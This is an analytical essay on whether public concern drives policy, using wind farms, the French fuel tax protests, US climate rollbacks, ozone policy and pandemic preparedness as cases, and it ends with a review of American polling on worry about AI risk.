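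Communities could not refuse the turbines, and companies chose the sites largely for their wind, so Stokes could compare similar areas that differed mainly in whether they got one. At the 2011 election, the Liberals' share of the vote was 4% to 10% lower in areas with an existing or planned turbine than in those without one. The effect extended about three kilometres. The same voters did not punish the national Liberal Party, which had no control over the policy, so they apparently knew which government was responsible.

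Stokes estimated that turbines reduced the Liberal vote by 6,050 across the province, well under 1% of the total. But the party had just lost its majority by one seat, and the media blamed rural anger over wind power. The government then in effect stopped approving new turbines. It gave way to a small group that had voted on the issue, although nine in ten people held the opposite view.

Wind farms do not always provoke this kind of backlash. In the United States, an estimate based on where companies built turbines suggests that 100 megawatts of new wind capacity raised the Democratic vote share by about 1.7 percentage points, with little sign that it hurt incumbents. One possible reason for the difference is that Ontario took away local control over wind farms, while many American landowners and counties earn money from them.

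In France, opposition to the cost of climate policy led to nationwide protests. President Emmanuel Macron's government planned to raise the tax on diesel by about 6.5 cents a litre in January 2019, partly to reduce emissions. On 17 November 2018, nearly 300,000 people in yellow safety vests blocked roads and roundabouts across the country. Less than three weeks later, the government cancelled the increase. The carbon tax stayed at its 2018 rate for years.

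A driver who used 1,000 litres of diesel a year would have paid about €65 more. That is roughly a quarter of 1% of an income of €25,000, much less than the 1% most people in Andre's survey said they would give. But fuel prices had already risen a lot that year, people in rural areas often had no alternative to driving, and the government had recently cut taxes on the wealthy. People who are willing in principle to pay for climate action may still refuse if they think others are paying less than their fair share.

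The revolt came weeks after the 1.5°C report and shortly before the climate wave peaked. High concern about climate change did not protect this policy, because the most determined people opposed it.

### American policy fell while concern held

The United States is the clearest case of climate policy changing independently of public concern. In August 2022 Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which set aside about $370 billion for energy and climate, much of it in tax credits for clean technology. No Republican voted for it, and the Senate passed it 51 to 50. In July 2025 a Republican Congress ended or shortened many of those credits, including the ones for wind, solar and electric cars. The Senate vote was again 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie both times.

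Public concern persisted in between. In the early 2020s, roughly two in five Americans told Gallup they worried a great deal about global warming, about as many as at the 2007 peak. In 2025, a record 48% expected it to pose a serious threat to them in their lifetime. In March 2026, 63% thought the government was doing too little to protect the environment. The thermostatic model predicts that demand for action will rise after cuts like these, but that demand had not stopped the cuts.

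The government also removed the legal basis for many of its climate rules. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that greenhouse gases were air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then concluded in its 2009 "endangerment finding" that these gases threaten public health and welfare. AP's *Public health, green groups sue EPA over repeal of rule* (2026) describes the finding as the basis for nearly all climate regulation under that law. On 12 February 2026 the EPA revoked the finding and abolished all its greenhouse gas limits for cars and trucks.

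The EPA justified repealing its 2009 endangerment finding mainly on legal grounds, arguing that Congress had never authorised it to set vehicle standards to address global climate change (Mondaq, *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*). Health and environmental groups sued within a week of the repeal, and 24 states followed in March. In June, opponents also sued over the procedure the agency had used (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process*).

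The case will probably reach the Supreme Court. ECNS's *U.S. states contest Environmental Protection Agency's rollback of greenhouse gas endangerment finding* (2026) cites a Harvard institute's warning that an EPA victory could permanently prevent later governments from regulating greenhouse gases from transport. If so, a president who wanted to restore the rules would need a new law from Congress, however worried the public was.

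Policy had also advanced without a rise in concern. The EPA made its endangerment finding in 2009 and set its first greenhouse gas limits for cars in 2010, when concern had fallen nearly to its 2004 level. Those rules owed more to a court ruling and a new president than to public concern. Congress passed no general limit on greenhouse gases when concern peaked in 2007.

Part of the explanation is a partisan gap that averages hide. Republican voters worry much less about the climate than Democrats do, and the politicians who reversed these policies depend on Republican votes. The issue's low salience explains more. In March 2026 almost nobody named the environment as the country's most important problem, so a politician could vote against climate policy without much fear of losing office. Money may matter too. *US Youth, Climate Coalition Sue to Stop Trump EPA*, an article in Common Dreams,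 which is sympathetic to the plaintiffs, says that the fossil fuel industry helped pay for Trump's return to office.

Supporters of the 2022 law had expected the people who benefited from it to defend it. Much of the new investment went to districts with Republican representatives, and in 2024 eighteen House Republicans asked their leader in a letter to keep some of the tax credits. Nearly all House Republicans still voted for the 2025 law. Three years of investment was not enough to make the policy hard to reverse, at least for a president whose party was united behind him.

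### Why ozone was easier

Governments dealt with a similar problem much more successfully in the 1980s. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used these gases in spray cans, refrigerators and air conditioners. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFCs by half, and they later decided to phase them out. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) reports that emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95% within about twenty years.

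Public alarm clearly contributed to the early limits on CFCs. After heavy news coverage in the 1970s, Americans cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the EPA banned CFCs in all but essential sprays. Sunstein points out that skin cancer is easy to imagine and that people can easily do without spray cans. Limiting climate change, by contrast, requires people to change how they travel and heat their homes, and the French government met public resistance when it pushed for such changes.

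European countries had access to the same science, but their publics were largely indifferent, and their governments listened to industry and relied mostly on voluntary codes. This comparison suggests that public alarm influenced policy, though the importance of CFC exports to the British economy may also explain some of the difference.

The American ban then changed what American companies wanted. They had already lost much of the aerosol market, so they had less to fear from a treaty and could earn more by selling a substitute. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, had dismissed the ozone theory as speculation in the 1970s. In 1986, as work on substitutes progressed, it publicly backed an international limit. Sunstein thinks it was probably protecting its reputation and hoping to sell the new products. A few large companies made most CFCs, so it mattered a great deal when one of them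 changed its position.

A treaty required more than alarm. Little happened in the early 1980s, when the Reagan administration was sceptical about new restrictions. In 1985 scientists reported a large hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which revived public interest. In 1987 the Senate voted 80 to 2 to ask the president for strong action. His officials disagreed until a study by the Council of Economic Advisers found that preventing deaths from skin cancer was worth far more than CFC controls would cost.

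The EPA estimated an even more lopsided result. It expected the treaty to bring the United States $3,575 billion in benefits, in 1985 dollars, at a cost of $21 billion, a ratio of about 170 to 1. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, the benefits would still have been $1,373 billion, about 65 times the cost. A government could justify the treaty with these numbers even if few voters cared about it. Influential studies of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, found that the United States would pay more than it gained. Most American companies and the Senate opposed that treaty.

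Low costs also made it easier to bring in poorer countries. The Montreal Protocol gave them ten extra years to comply and led to a fund to help them switch, while trade penalties discouraged countries from cheating. As Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) explains, substitutes for CFCs were good enough that rich countries could afford to pay poorer ones not to build CFC industries. The likely victims of climate change, however, are relatively poor and cannot pay the rich to cut their emissions.

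Daniel Magraw criticised Sunstein's article for playing down the differences between the two problems and relying too heavily on cost-benefit analysis, according to the editors' summary of his response in a 2008 version of the article. The EPA's numbers do depend on debatable choices, such as how much a life saved in 2150 is worth today. But Sunstein's argument holds as long as officials at the time believed the treaty was a bargain, and the evidence that they did is strong.

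Alarm about the ozone layer probably added most in the 1970s, when it led to a cheap ban on CFCs in aerosol sprays that gave American companies a reason to develop substitutes. By 1987 the low cost of replacing CFCs mattered more, since European governments signed the Montreal Protocol without much public pressure at home. Something similar may be happening slowly with the climate. In 2000 a German government that included the Greens began to subsidise solar power generously, and the growing market helped manufacturers lower their prices. Solar electricity became more than 80% cheaper during the 2010s. Countries whose voters rarely think about the climate now build solar farms because they are cheap.

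## What did COVID-19 change in pandemic preparedness?

If widespread concern were enough to make governments prepare for a danger, they should now be well prepared for pandemics. Few people vote on the basis of climate change, but COVID-19 dominated public life for about two years. In April 2020, 45% of Americans told Gallup it was the country's most important problem, so the issue had salience as well as public awareness and concern. Global Issues' *The race to build a pandemic-proof world* (2026) reports that the World Health Organization (WHO) counts more than seven million deaths. Gulf News' *World leaders renew commitment to pandemic preparedness* (2026) cites a higher estimate from WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, of more than 20 million deaths above the normal number between 2020 and 2023, along with economic losses of over $10 trillion.

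Governments did much more to respond to COVID-19 than to prepare for the next pandemic. This is why people often cite COVID-19 when arguing about whether an AI accident would change policy.

### A fast response to the emergency

On 4 March 2020, members of the US Congress introduced a bill giving federal agencies $8.3 billion to fight the virus. It became law two days later. Three weeks after that, the CARES Act provided about $2 trillion for households, companies and hospitals. Regulators approved the first vaccines less than a year after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome.

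*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) lists eleven American laws on COVID-19 passed between March and August 2020. All funded economic relief, testing or care, or loosened the rules of existing programmes. None was designed to prevent a similar crisis. Congress did learn from experience in a limited way, for example by changing the terms of its loans to small businesses after owners complained. But these changes only improved the relief and did not prepare the country for another pandemic.

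Relief brings visible benefits sooner than preparation does. A household that received a cheque in April 2020 had noticed the benefit by May, while a laboratory that can identify a new virus may have no visible benefit for 20 years.

### Panic and neglect before 2020

In 2019, before COVID-19 appeared, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board warned of "a cycle of panic and neglect" in pandemic preparedness. WHO and the World Bank had set up this independent group after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. It had reviewed recommendations from earlier panels on the 2009 influenza pandemic and on Ebola, and found that governments had carried out many of them poorly or not at all.

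American budgets show the cycle. SARS, a coronavirus that killed more than 770 people worldwide from late 2002, led governments to rewrite their shared rules on reporting outbreaks. A deadly bird flu then alarmed Congress, which approved about $6 billion for pandemic flu in 2005 and 2006. Meanwhile, regular federal grants for state and local health emergencies, which had grown after the anthrax letters of 2001, fell from about $940 million in 2002 to $675 million in 2020, a drop of about half after inflation. A similar programme for hospitals fell from about $515 million in 2004 to $276 million in 2020.

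Congress approved about another $7.7 billion during the 2009 influenza pandemic, which turned out to be milder than officials had feared. WHO, short of money after the financial crisis, later cut its budget for outbreaks and crises from about $469 million in 2012–13 to $228 million in 2014–15. Ebola spread through West Africa just as the smaller budget took effect. Congress responded with $5.4 billion in December 2014. By early 2018 the part for detecting diseases abroad was running out, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) planned to scale back its work in 39 of 49 countries.

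California saved little money by neglecting its medical stockpile. After the bird flu scare, the state spent more than $200 million on mobile hospitals, ventilators and about 50 million protective masks. In 2011, during a budget crisis, it stopped paying to maintain them, which saved at most $5.8 million a year, less than 3% of what they had cost. It gave away or lost most of this equipment before COVID-19 arrived.

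Some countries remembered the lessons of earlier outbreaks. Taiwan set up a permanent command centre for epidemics after SARS. In 2015, South Korea had 186 cases of MERS, another coronavirus, and 38 people died. The country then changed its laws so that companies could sell new tests quickly in an emergency and officials could trace contacts more easily. In 2020 it approved its first COVID-19 test about a week after officials asked companies to develop one. These earlier outbreaks were much smaller than COVID-19, but each was a clear national failure that ended within months, and officials then had time to correct what had gone wrong.

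### What governments have adopted since 2020

The ladder of policy responses gives a mixed picture of the years since COVID-19 began.

| Measure | What it commits governments to | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN declarations of 2023 and 2026 | Statements of intent | The second meeting renewed the promises of the first |
| Amended International Health Regulations | Legal duties to report outbreaks and build capacity, without penalties | In force for most countries, but not the United States |
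| Pandemic Agreement | Legal duties on prevention and on sharing vaccines, without penalties | Adopted, but not open for signature |
| Pandemic Fund | Voluntary contributions | Operating, with a small share of the estimated need |
| US preparedness plan | A large investment over seven to ten years | Congress never provided most of the money |

The declarations are on the lowest rung. In The Independent Panel's *The power to lead for a safer world* (2025), the group that reviewed the world's response to COVID-19 summed up the 2023 declaration as "important words, not enough material progress". Three years later, the draft for the next one, the United Nations' *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026), still described the world as "insufficiently prepared". (PPPR stands for pandemic prevention, preparedness and response.)

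The most solid legal result is the set of amendments to the International Health Regulations that governments agreed in June 2024. Most countries have had to follow them since September 2025. The amendments add a "pandemic emergency" as the highest level of alert and require each country to name an authority to carry out the rules. A country that reports an outbreak late still faces no fine, so the regulations are closer to a disclosure rule than to a binding limit with penalties. The United States proposed the first amendments in 2022 under President Biden but rejected the final version under President Trump.

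The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO members adopted on 20 May 2025, does not bind any country yet, although WHO describes it as legally binding. The members postponed the hardest question to an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS), and countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the members finish the annex (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, 2026). After that, 60 countries must ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

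The annex is meant to set the terms of an exchange. Countries that discover a dangerous virus would quickly share samples and genetic data, and in return they would get access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. Poorer countries have good reason to insist on that access. In 2007, Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because it expected companies to use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford.

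Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would aim to supply WHO with 20% of their production during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation, according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article in Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement. The annex still has to define which manufacturers count as participating.

Richer countries want companies and researchers to be able to use the genetic data anonymously. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* points out that this would make the bargain unenforceable in practice, because nobody would know who the users were. The first deadline for the annex passed in May 2026. A ninth round of talks ended in November without a final text, and negotiators planned three more before a new deadline in May 2027, according to Boursorama's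 *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reported that a few delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes.

More public concern would not necessarily resolve this dispute. Frightened voters in a rich country want their government to secure vaccines for them first, and in 2021 rich countries' governments did this by buying most of the early supply. Concern can therefore strengthen support for preparedness at home while making an international agreement harder to reach.

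### A fund without a steady income

In 2021 the High Level Independent Panel convened by the G20 group of large economies proposed a Global Health Threats Fund that would receive $10 billion a year, with a board to oversee the whole system. Governments instead created the much smaller Pandemic Fund at the World Bank in 2022. Donors provided or promised about $2 billion in its first two years. The fund then asked for another $2 billion and had pledges for about half of it by the end of 2024. Those pledges included up to $667 million from the United States, which depended on Congress.

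WHO and the World Bank had estimated that preparedness needed an extra $10.5 billion a year in international funding. If donors honoured every pledge made by the end of 2024, the Pandemic Fund would have about $3 billion for roughly its first five years, or $600 million a year, about 6% of the extra money needed. The fund has paid for laboratories and disease monitoring in dozens of countries, but it depends on new pledges from donors every few years.

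Most of those donors pay from their aid budgets. The Independent Panel's *Financing Pandemic Readiness* (2025) criticised the system as fragmented and too reliant on development money. That reliance became a problem when aid fell. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board concluded in May 2026 that a decade of investment had not kept pace with the risk, and that development assistance was falling to levels not seen since 2009 (*The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage*).

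Related health programmes lost money too. *Donor Nation Cuts to Global Health Financing Affect Millions* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) reports that donors had pledged $11.85 billion of the $18 billion sought for 2026 to 2028 by the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Nine of the ten largest donors reduced their pledges. The clinics and laboratories the fund supports are often the first to see patients with a new disease, although preventing pandemics is not its purpose. In September 2026, however, *Financial Boost For Global Health On Sidelines Of UN General Assembly* (Cullinan, 2026) reported several significant new pledges to global health.

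### American plans and American cuts

In September 2021 the Biden administration published a plan to spend $65.3 billion over seven to ten years on preparing for pandemics. Officials compared its ambition to the Apollo moon programme. The largest part, about $24 billion, was for designing and making vaccines faster. The whole plan would have cost less than 2% of the roughly $4.6 trillion that Congress approved for COVID-19 relief.

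Congress provided very little of the money sought for the Biden administration's pandemic preparedness plan. In November 2021 the House of Representatives included about $10 billion for pandemic preparedness and public health in a large spending bill, but the bill did not pass the Senate. Biden asked for $88 billion over five years in March 2022, also without success. The smaller law that replaced the House bill that August included no money for the plan. In December 2022 Congress created a permanent White House office for pandemic preparedness and passed several reforms of the health agencies, but it still did not provide the money Biden had requested. The administration later used $5 billion of leftover relief money to develop better coronavirus vaccines and treatments.

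The House bill failed in the Senate only 21 months after the first emergency law. Americans were still dying of COVID-19 in large numbers in December 2021, as the Omicron variant spread. The pandemic was still a major public concern, so fading memories cannot fully explain why Congress rejected the money. Preparing for the next pandemic had to compete with childcare, climate measures and health insurance in the same bill.

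The Trump administration reversed much of what remained. In 2025 it dismantled the main US aid agency, left the new White House office largely unstaffed and cancelled 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. (These vaccines give cells instructions for making a harmless part of a virus, so that the immune system learns to recognise it.) On his first day back in office, Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO, and the US government says the withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. WHO lost its largest government donor, having already cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth.

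### Why concern did not last

By the end of 2022, hardly any Americans still named COVID-19 as the country's most important problem, partly because the emergency response had succeeded. Vaccines and earlier infections had made the disease much less dangerous for most people, and attention had shifted to inflation and the war in Ukraine. In the thermostatic model, public demand for action falls when people think the government has done enough, and many people probably did not distinguish between ending one pandemic and preparing for another.

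The pandemic also left some people afraid of the next virus and others afraid that governments would again close schools and require vaccines. By September 2021 at least 26 American states had passed laws that permanently limited the powers of public health officials. These laws were a large policy response to COVID-19 and to real public anger, but they did the opposite of what most preparedness experts wanted.

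Similar fears affected the international talks. Opponents claimed that the Pandemic Agreement would let WHO impose lockdowns and vaccination, although Article 22 gives it no power to do either. People also never agreed whether to blame a laboratory in Wuhan, the trade in wild animals or their own government, and each explanation calls for a different policy.

Fatigue may also have reduced attention to other dangers. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* used Google searches to compare public interest in 18 hurricanes: six before COVID-19, six during it and six afterwards. Interest was significantly lower during and after the pandemic than before it. The study attributes this to a flood of information, misinformation and political polarisation, which made people less responsive to stories about disasters. The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, because each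 period included only six hurricanes and hurricanes differ greatly in the damage they do.

Business Standard's *World is more vulnerable to pandemics despite Covid-19 lessons, warns WHO* describes experts' concern about "equity fatigue", a growing reluctance among governments to prioritize fair access to vaccines because it is expensive and politically difficult.

### Voters reward relief more than prevention

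Politicians may also neglect preparation because it wins them few votes. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared each of more than 3,000 American counties with itself across the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, allowing for national changes between elections. When a county received more disaster relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, the president's party did better there. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection and training for firefighters, had no effect on the vote on average.

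Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on disaster preparedness reduced damage by more than $7 within a single election cycle and by about $15 in total. At that rate, a president who spent $100 million could prevent about $1.5 billion of damage without gaining any votes. The estimates come from floods, storms and similar disasters, so they do not show the return on a disease laboratory, and an average return is a poor guide to what the next dollar would achieve.

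Previous research suggested five possible reasons for voters' indifference to disaster preparation. Relief often goes directly to individuals, while everyone shares the benefits of preparations such as a flood barrier. News outlets cover rescues more than maintenance. A disaster may not come until the president who funded the preparations has left office. Nobody can see the damage that preparations prevent. Finally, voters may care more about the present than the future.

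Impatience cannot be the whole explanation, because nearly half of the estimated benefit arrived within one election cycle. The difficulty of seeing disasters that were prevented seems more important, and it is probably greater for pandemics than for floods. People can see a new wall hold back floodwater, but if health officials contain an outbreak after 50 cases, many people will conclude that it was never dangerous.

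Experience with disasters does not necessarily increase support for spending on preparedness. In survey research, Americans who lived in places prone to wildfires or hurricanes were no more willing to support it than people who faced little danger. However, the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of a 2022 study, concludes that voters are more interested in funding preparedness than legislators think, and that legislators could use this to improve their chances of re-election.

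Both findings can be true. Voters may favour preparedness when asked about it but not know whether their government has paid for any. If so, politicians could gain by publicising what they have built, and campaigners could help by praising those who fund preparedness before a disaster. Neither would need to make people more afraid of pandemics.

### Can a crisis that lasts for years focus attention?

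Many commentators called COVID-19 a focusing event. DeLeo and colleagues, including Thomas Birkland, checked it against Birkland's definition and found that it fitted only partly. It was rare and harmful, but not sudden in the way an earthquake is, and it affected the whole world instead of one area or community. Officials also knew about it before the public did. American health agencies were already preparing by 4 January 2020, and the New York Times first reported on it on 6 January.

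The pandemic still dominated official attention. The researchers counted mentions of new diseases in the record of congressional debates and in the New York Times from 1995 to the summer of 2020. COVID-19 increased mentions in both much more than SARS, Ebola or the flu outbreaks of those years. The researchers then classified outbreaks by how quickly cases rose and how long the crisis lasted, to explain how an event could attract so much attention but lead to so little prevention.

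| | Short crisis | Long crisis |
|---|---|---|
| **Cases rise slowly** | Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s and 2000s: little attention in the United States | Bird flu: time to prepare before a pandemic |
| **Cases rise quickly** | SARS: a burst of attention that soon faded | COVID-19: repeated chances to pass laws, mostly used for relief |

Bird flu never infected more than 120 people in a year during that outbreak, but the threat lasted long enough for American officials to reconsider how they managed health emergencies and who was liable if a vaccine caused harm. In 2006 Congress also created an agency to develop drugs and vaccines for emergencies, which later helped pay for COVID-19 vaccines. This slow threat may have led to better preparation than a fast-moving pandemic because officials didn't have to deal with an emergency at the same time.

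During a long crisis, the same officials and lawmakers have to manage the emergency and learn from it. Once they have more time to think about prevention, the public may be tired of the subject. In 2020 the pandemic also disrupted Congress. Members worked from home between March and June and later voted in small groups, which left less time for other business and fewer chances to exchange ideas.

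This explanation fits the United States better than some other countries. DeLeo and colleagues expected little learning from short outbreaks such as SARS, but Taiwan and South Korea learned a great deal from theirs. They also thought Congress would probably reform American public health once COVID-19 receded. Congress passed some reforms but did not fund them enough to match the changes made after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

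### The case that preparedness has improved

Pledges and budgets may give too bleak a picture, because some of the most useful gains since 2020 are scientific, and that knowledge will survive even if governments cancel research contracts. Researchers now know that mRNA vaccines work in people and can be made in huge quantities, and they can adapt the method to a new virus once they have its genetic sequence. Many countries also learned to sequence viruses quickly and to look for them in sewage, which can reveal an outbreak even if few sick people see a doctor.

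Institutions have changed too. Gulf News reports that countries have set up new centres to monitor epidemics, share pathogens and make vaccines locally. WHO's members agreed in 2022 to raise their compulsory contributions gradually so that it would rely less on voluntary donations. They also amended the health regulations and adopted a pandemic treaty within about five years of the first COVID-19 cases. That is not slow for an agreement among more than 190 countries, so the treaty's unfinished annex can be seen as a delay rather than a failure.

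The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board has accepted part of this case. In its *State of the World's Preparedness* (2023), it found many achievements since COVID-19 but called preparedness "perilously fragile". Its 2026 report concluded that growing risks were offsetting the improvements. WHO detected nearly twice as many health emergencies in 2024 as in 2015, according to Business Standard, but better detection, rather than growing risk, may explain some of that increase.

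Recent mpox outbreaks tested these improvements, with poor results. Business Standard reports that mpox vaccines took 24 to 27 months to reach low-income countries, compared with 17 months for COVID-19 vaccines. Mpox frightened rich countries much less, so companies and donors had less reason to hurry. But mpox vaccines already existed, which should have saved time. The delay suggests that scientific progress has not solved the problem of paying for vaccines and delivering them to poor people.

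The most durable gains seem to be those that do not need a new political decision every year, such as scientific knowledge and legal duties. Stockpiles, trained staff and spare factory capacity are easier to lose because few people notice them between pandemics and few companies can profit from them.

Some health leaders have responded by seeking another source of support. At the World Health Summit in October 2026, officials and drug company executives urged governments to treat pandemic preparedness as "biodefence", a core part of national security instead of optional health spending (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic ‘Biodefence’, Industry And Health Leaders Urge*). The drug companies would gain from such spending, but the idea has a sensible basis, because defence ministries keep buying equipment in years when few voters are thinking about war.

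## How worried is the public about AI, and what raised the worry?

Worry about pandemics faded after the emergency passed, but worry about AI was still growing in the autumn of 2026. The share of people who say they are worried about AI depends heavily on what the poll asks. In American polls taken weeks apart, 73% said they were concerned about AI as a threat to human survival, while 33% saw a high risk that it would cause human extinction.

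### Counting the people who think of AI unprompted

The Existential Risk Observatory began measuring awareness of AI as an extinction risk in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release. For each survey, it recruited about 300 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. It asked them to name the three most likely causes of human extinction within 100 years, and counted the answers "robots" and "computers" as AI, but not "technology".

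With samples this small, some of the change between surveys is luck. For a share p in a sample of n people, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). A change between two surveys has a larger margin, because both readings are uncertain:

margin for a change = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

| Survey | Share naming AI | Margin of error (points) | Rise since the last survey (points) | Margin for that rise (points) |
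|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | ±2.9 | | |
| April 2023 | 12% | ±3.7 | 5 | ±4.7 |
| April 2024 | 15% | ±4.0 | 3 | ±5.5 |
| December 2025 | 24% | ±4.8 | 9 | ±6.3 |
| Summer 2026 | 34% | ±5.4 | 10 | ±7.2 |

The two latest rises are too large to be chance. The rise after ChatGPT's release only just exceeds its margin of error, and would not have done so if two people had answered differently. The rise in the year to April 2024 could easily be chance.

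The Observatory also suggested, more tentatively, that awareness was rising faster than before. If the last two surveys were about nine months apart, awareness rose by 1.1 points a month between them, compared with 0.45 points a month over the previous 20 months. Awareness may well be rising faster, but these surveys can't establish it, because the difference of about 0.7 points a month is smaller than its margin of error of about 1.0.

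These margins cover only random sampling error. People who sign up to Prolific spend time online and may hear more about AI than other Americans. A survey by YouGov (2025) gives some reason to suspect this. In August 2025 it showed 1,128 Americans a list of possible causes of extinction and let them pick up to three, and 16% picked "robots / artificial intelligence". Four months later, 24% of the Observatory's respondents named AI without a list, even though in Britain offering a list had gone with a higher figure for AI. YouGov's respondents picked only about two causes each, which explains part of the gap, and awareness may have risen in between. Still, 34% is probably too high for the country as a whole. The upward trend can still be right if the kind of people who use Prolific has not changed much.

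Limiting people to three answers can also make the share who name AI depend on which other risks they have in mind. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, were surprised that voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to name AI. One possible reason was that these voters seldom named climate change, which left space on their list. YouGov's American figures show a similar pattern. Republicans picked AI slightly more often than Democrats did (18% against 12%), but 56% of Democrats picked climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. Awareness of AI could therefore appear to rise because people had stopped thinking about pandemics. The Observatory could check this by publishing how often people gave each of the other answers.

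### Why 73% and 33% can both be right

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in late September that 38% of Americans were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked people in mid-October to rate several risks from the growth of AI, one-third saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

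Someone who gives AI a 5% chance of ending humanity can be "somewhat concerned" that it "could potentially" happen without calling the risk high. Suppose that out of 100 people, 33 put the chance above 20%, 40 put it between 1% and 20%, and 27 put it below 1%. If people are concerned about any chance above 1% but call only a chance above 20% high, a pollster who asks about concern will find 73%, and one who asks whether the risk is high will find 33%. Real opinions vary at least this much. Elsey and Moss cite an earlier American survey in which the most common estimate was about 1% and the median about 15%.

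Other polls from 2026 fit the same explanation. *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (The Blaze, 2026) summarises a September Politico poll that let respondents choose among several levels of risk. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) covers an early summer poll in which 3,008 registered voters said whether they thought extinction was likely.

| What people said | Share |
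|---|---|
| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain) | 27% |
| The risk of extinction is high (ABC, Washington Post and Ipsos) | 33% |
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, or the risk is significant (Politico) | 37% |
| Very concerned about a threat to survival (Quinnipiac) | 38% |
| The risk that AI will destroy humanity is at least moderate (Politico) | 63% |
| Very or somewhat concerned about a threat to survival (Quinnipiac) | 73% |

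About a third of Americans seem to hold a strong version of this fear, and roughly another third a weaker one. This summary is more useful than any single figure, but it assumes that the people in each survey would have answered the other surveys' questions in much the same way.

Poll results also depend on whether the question names AI. In June 2025, YouGov (2025) found that 43% of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race. In March 2026, 41% told YouGov they were concerned that "a technology" would do so. Since AI is a technology, the broader question should have produced the higher figure, particularly nine months later. Many people apparently don't think of AI until a pollster mentions it.

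Results also vary with who is asked. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared how many people in three groups agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 national poll, 70% of voters agreed. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. Among people attending a Harvard talk on why AI might kill everyone, 93% agreed before the talk began.

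### Most people fear something else more

In the October poll, fewer people rated extinction a high risk than any other risk. By comparison, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack into secure computers, 65% that many jobs would be lost, 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions, and 54% that economic inequality would grow. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

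Americans also expect AI to affect society more than it affects them. In spring 2026, 61% told YouGov (2026) that it would affect society a lot, but only 19% expected it to affect their own lives a lot. 46% expected the effects on society to be negative, and 28% expected negative effects on themselves. This may be one reason so few people treat AI as a priority when they vote.

### Concern rose in 2023, and priority in 2026

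The Pew Research Center (2026) surveys a standing panel of Americans about AI, mostly online. The share who felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022. It had risen to 52% by August 2023 (TechSpot, *52% of Americans now more concerned than excited about AI*) and was 50% two years later. Broad concern therefore jumped in the months after ChatGPT appeared, then stayed roughly level.

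Reuters/Ipsos polls also show that worry was already high in 2023 and has risen only a little since. In May 2023, 61% of Americans thought AI could threaten civilisation (Reuters, 2023, *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say*). That year 68% were worried about the increased use of AI. By 2026 the figure was 73% (Lange and Rozen, 2026, *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work*). Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI improved for two years before cooling in 2026, most of all among young adults.

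General opinions did not change much over the summer of 2026 either. In September, 53% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little different from March. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, the highest share since the pollsters first asked in March. That was three points more than in August, but with 1,277 respondents, and about as many the month before, the margin of error for a change between the two polls is almost four points.

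Americans have begun to give AI a higher priority. Navigator Research, a progressive polling group, asks them to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share who included AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in early October, according to its report *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By then AI had caught up with crime and taxes, but it was still far behind inflation (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and healthcare (41%).

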